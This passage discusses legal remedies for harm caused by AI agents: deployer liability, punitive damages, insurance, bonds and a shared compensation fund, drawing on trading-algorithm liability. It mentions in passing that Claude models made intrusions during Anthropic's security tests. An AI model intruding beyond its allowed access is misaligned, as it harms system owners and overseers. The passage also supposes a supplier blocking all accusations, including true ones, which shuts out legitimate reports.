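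Under the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and could then try to recover the money, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A deployer using a free model from an unknown foreign developer would therefore have a reason to watch the model closely, or to choose a supplier that could pay.

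### Punitive damages after a small accident

Some harms are so large that no developer or deployer could pay for them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should make the company pay punitive damages that reflect the larger danger.

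Suppose an AI system has a one in a million chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company would be bankrupt long before it paid $1 trillion. If the system also has a one in 100 chance each year of a related minor accident, punitive damages of $100 million for each one would make the company's expected bill $1 million a year. The company would then have a reason to spend up to $1 million a year on preventing the catastrophe.

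The intrusions by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests are the kind of event Weil seems to have in mind. The known losses were small, so ordinary damages would probably be small too, but a more capable model that made the same mistake could do far more harm. Weil's approach also partly addresses a problem in Chen and Hua's model, where higher damages for ordinary accidents do not encourage research that prevents only catastrophes. If a court based the award on how much catastrophic risk remained, that research would reduce the award.

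The court would need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100, the awards based on them would too. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the minor accident in the example did $1 million of harm, the award would be 100 times the ordinary damages. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and perhaps a change in constitutional law.

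Large awards could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only by searching its own records. A company that expected to pay $100 million for each accident it found might search less carefully. A legislature could reduce the award for companies that report an accident promptly, but a large discount would defeat the purpose of the damages.

### Compulsory insurance

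Insurance is a more conventional way to deal with deployers that can't pay. In the accident model, an owner who can pay at most $500 in damages reviews each accusation for only 2.2 minutes because of that limit. If the law required this owner to have cover for the full $10,000 of harm and every victim made a claim, an insurer that could observe the review would charge about $33 an email for 2.2 minutes of review and $2 for 7.8 minutes, before its own costs and profit. The owner would save $31 in premiums by spending another $5.60 on review.

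If the insurer couldn't observe the review, it would have to charge every customer the same premium. The owner would then lose only $100 of its own from a failure and would stop reviewing. Claims would average $100 an email, so the premium would be at least that much, and the owner would no longer send an email worth $20 to it. Compulsory insurance would still protect the strangers, but by ending an activity that could have been worthwhile with careful review.

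A study of leaking fuel tanks suggests that insurance premiums can change behaviour. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years. This supports charging by risk rather than compulsory cover, since owners had protection under both systems.

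Insurers of AI agents could begin with discounts for safeguards that are easy to inspect, such as hard blocks and separate test databases. For human review, they could base the premium on how many planted false accusations the reviewers stopped, a test that regulators might also use.

Insurers also need a history of losses, and AI agents have only a short one. A new model can make last year's claims a poor guide to next year's. Thousands of deployers may use the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. If deployers can't get cover, making it compulsory amounts to banning them from using agents. Insurance also pays only when someone makes a claim, so it wouldn't help a stranger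 who never learned why they were fired.

### Bonds and collateral

A deployer could instead deposit money before its agent starts work and lose it if the agent harms someone. The invented firm might have to deposit $10,000 before sending any accusations. At 5% interest, the deposit would cost the firm $500 a year even if nothing went wrong, but the firm would no longer have to convince an insurer that it was careful.

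One deposit may not be enough. If the firm sent 1,000 unreviewed emails a year, about ten would fail, and compensating the first victim would use up the bond. With 7.8 minutes of review, it would expect about one failure every five years. The firm would have much less reason to keep reviewing unless it had to top up the bond after each payment before restarting the agent.

A bond can also make a deployer easier to find. An online service could refuse access to agents without a registered bond, then use the registration to identify who was responsible for a flood of automated queries. This would help most against agents that need access to other companies' systems. Email is open to almost anyone, so the accusation agent could avoid the requirement unless email providers enforced it too.

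Evidence from the oil industry shows that requiring bonds can change how small firms behave. Boomhower (2014), in the working paper *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small, and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed reduced oil production by about 4% on average. Production by the largest 20% didn't change. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

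This is some of the best evidence for the own-stake hypothesis. Oil spills were as harmful after the rule as before, yet small firms changed their behaviour when they had more to lose. Large firms, which already had assets at risk, kept producing as before. Some of the improvement may have come from careless firms leaving rather than remaining firms taking more care. This makes little difference to outsiders, but a bond could also drive out a careful small deployer that couldn't raise the money.

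### Yadav's case against liability

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) doubts that courts can control automated trading by making each firm pay for its own mistakes. Yadav argues that all three liability standards in US securities law (intent, negligence and strict liability) fail when algorithms trade too fast for people to intervene and errors spread from one market to another.

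A fraud rule that prohibits intentional wrongdoing works for obvious manipulation, such as when the broker Trillium placed fake orders 46,000 times to move prices. But an algorithm may send and cancel thousands of orders to get a better place in the queue, which makes trading harder for everyone else. The firm disrupts trading deliberately but may not intend to deceive anyone, so the fraud rule is unlikely to apply.

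Negligence is hard to apply to high-speed trading algorithms because programmers must write the instructions before they know what the market will do, so even careful firms will make some errors. If courts tolerate these errors, firms have little reason to prevent them. But if courts are strict, firms may take more risks elsewhere to recover the cost of their precautions, and regulators will have more violations than they can pursue. A small, reasonable risk can also end in a very large loss, because other algorithms react to a false price before anyone can correct it, and traders who normally buy and sell all day may leave the market.

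Strict liability avoids arguments about what was reasonable, but Yadav thinks it requires firms to prepare for losses they can't predict. A toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can estimate its damages and set money aside, but a trading firm's losses depend on how thousands of other algorithms respond. If both a cautious strategy and a risky one could bankrupt the firm, it might as well choose the more profitable one.

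It can also be hard to decide who contributed to a loss. When a faulty Goldman Sachs algorithm bought about 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes, other firms kept trading with it. Perhaps their algorithms should have stopped, but if every algorithm stopped whenever prices looked strange, investors might have nobody to trade with. Detailed records don't always settle the matter. US regulators first linked the 2010 flash crash to a large sale by a Kansas mutual fund, and five years later accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of helping to cause it with fake orders.

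Yadav's argument against strict liability goes too far in one respect, because a firm can respond to the average cost of errors without predicting each one. A firm that can't estimate the average might trade less or hold more capital. Some large errors are also easy to prevent, like the one that nearly destroyed Knight Capital. But Yadav's point about limited assets is hard to answer, since Knight needed a rescue to cover its own trading losses, before paying other investors anything.

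### A shared fund and its problems

Yadav proposes making exchanges cover the losses that a trader can't pay, even if the exchange wasn't careless. Exchanges see orders first, know each trader's history and can halt trading. But they earn fees from the busiest traders, which makes them reluctant to punish those traders. Liability would give exchanges a financial reason to supervise traders.

Exchanges would also pay into a "market disruption fund". Harmed investors would claim from the fund, which would then try to recover the money from the trader. Markets Media reports that the fund would draw first on the responsible exchange's own reserve, then on the general reserve. Yadav compares the fund to US deposit insurance, in which riskier banks pay more. Exchanges would have a reason to watch one another, since one exchange's poor supervision could cost them all.

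Traders would probably pay for the fund through higher fees and pass some of the cost to investors. Yadav also concedes that traders might take more risks if an exchange and an industry fund backed them. A large enough loss could still bankrupt the exchange or empty the fund. Sharing losses also weakens each exchange's incentive to prevent them, which is already a problem. *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets* points out that an exchange keeps the business it wins through lax supervision but shares the risk of losses with its competitors. Charging the responsible exchange first should reduce this problem, as long as its reserve is large enough that losing it would hurt the exchange.

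The closest equivalent to an exchange for AI agents is probably the company that supplies the model or the platform. These suppliers could pay into a fund that compensates people who can show that an agent harmed them but can't identify its deployer. Neither insurance nor a bond does this by itself. An untraceable deployer would still have nothing to lose, but suppliers would have a reason to keep track of who was running each agent and to cut off customers whose agents kept generating claims.

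Suppliers would find this harder than exchanges do, because an exchange can see a share price collapse within seconds, whereas a false accusation can look exactly like a true one. A supplier that had to pay for false accusations might therefore block all accusations, including reports of real misconduct.
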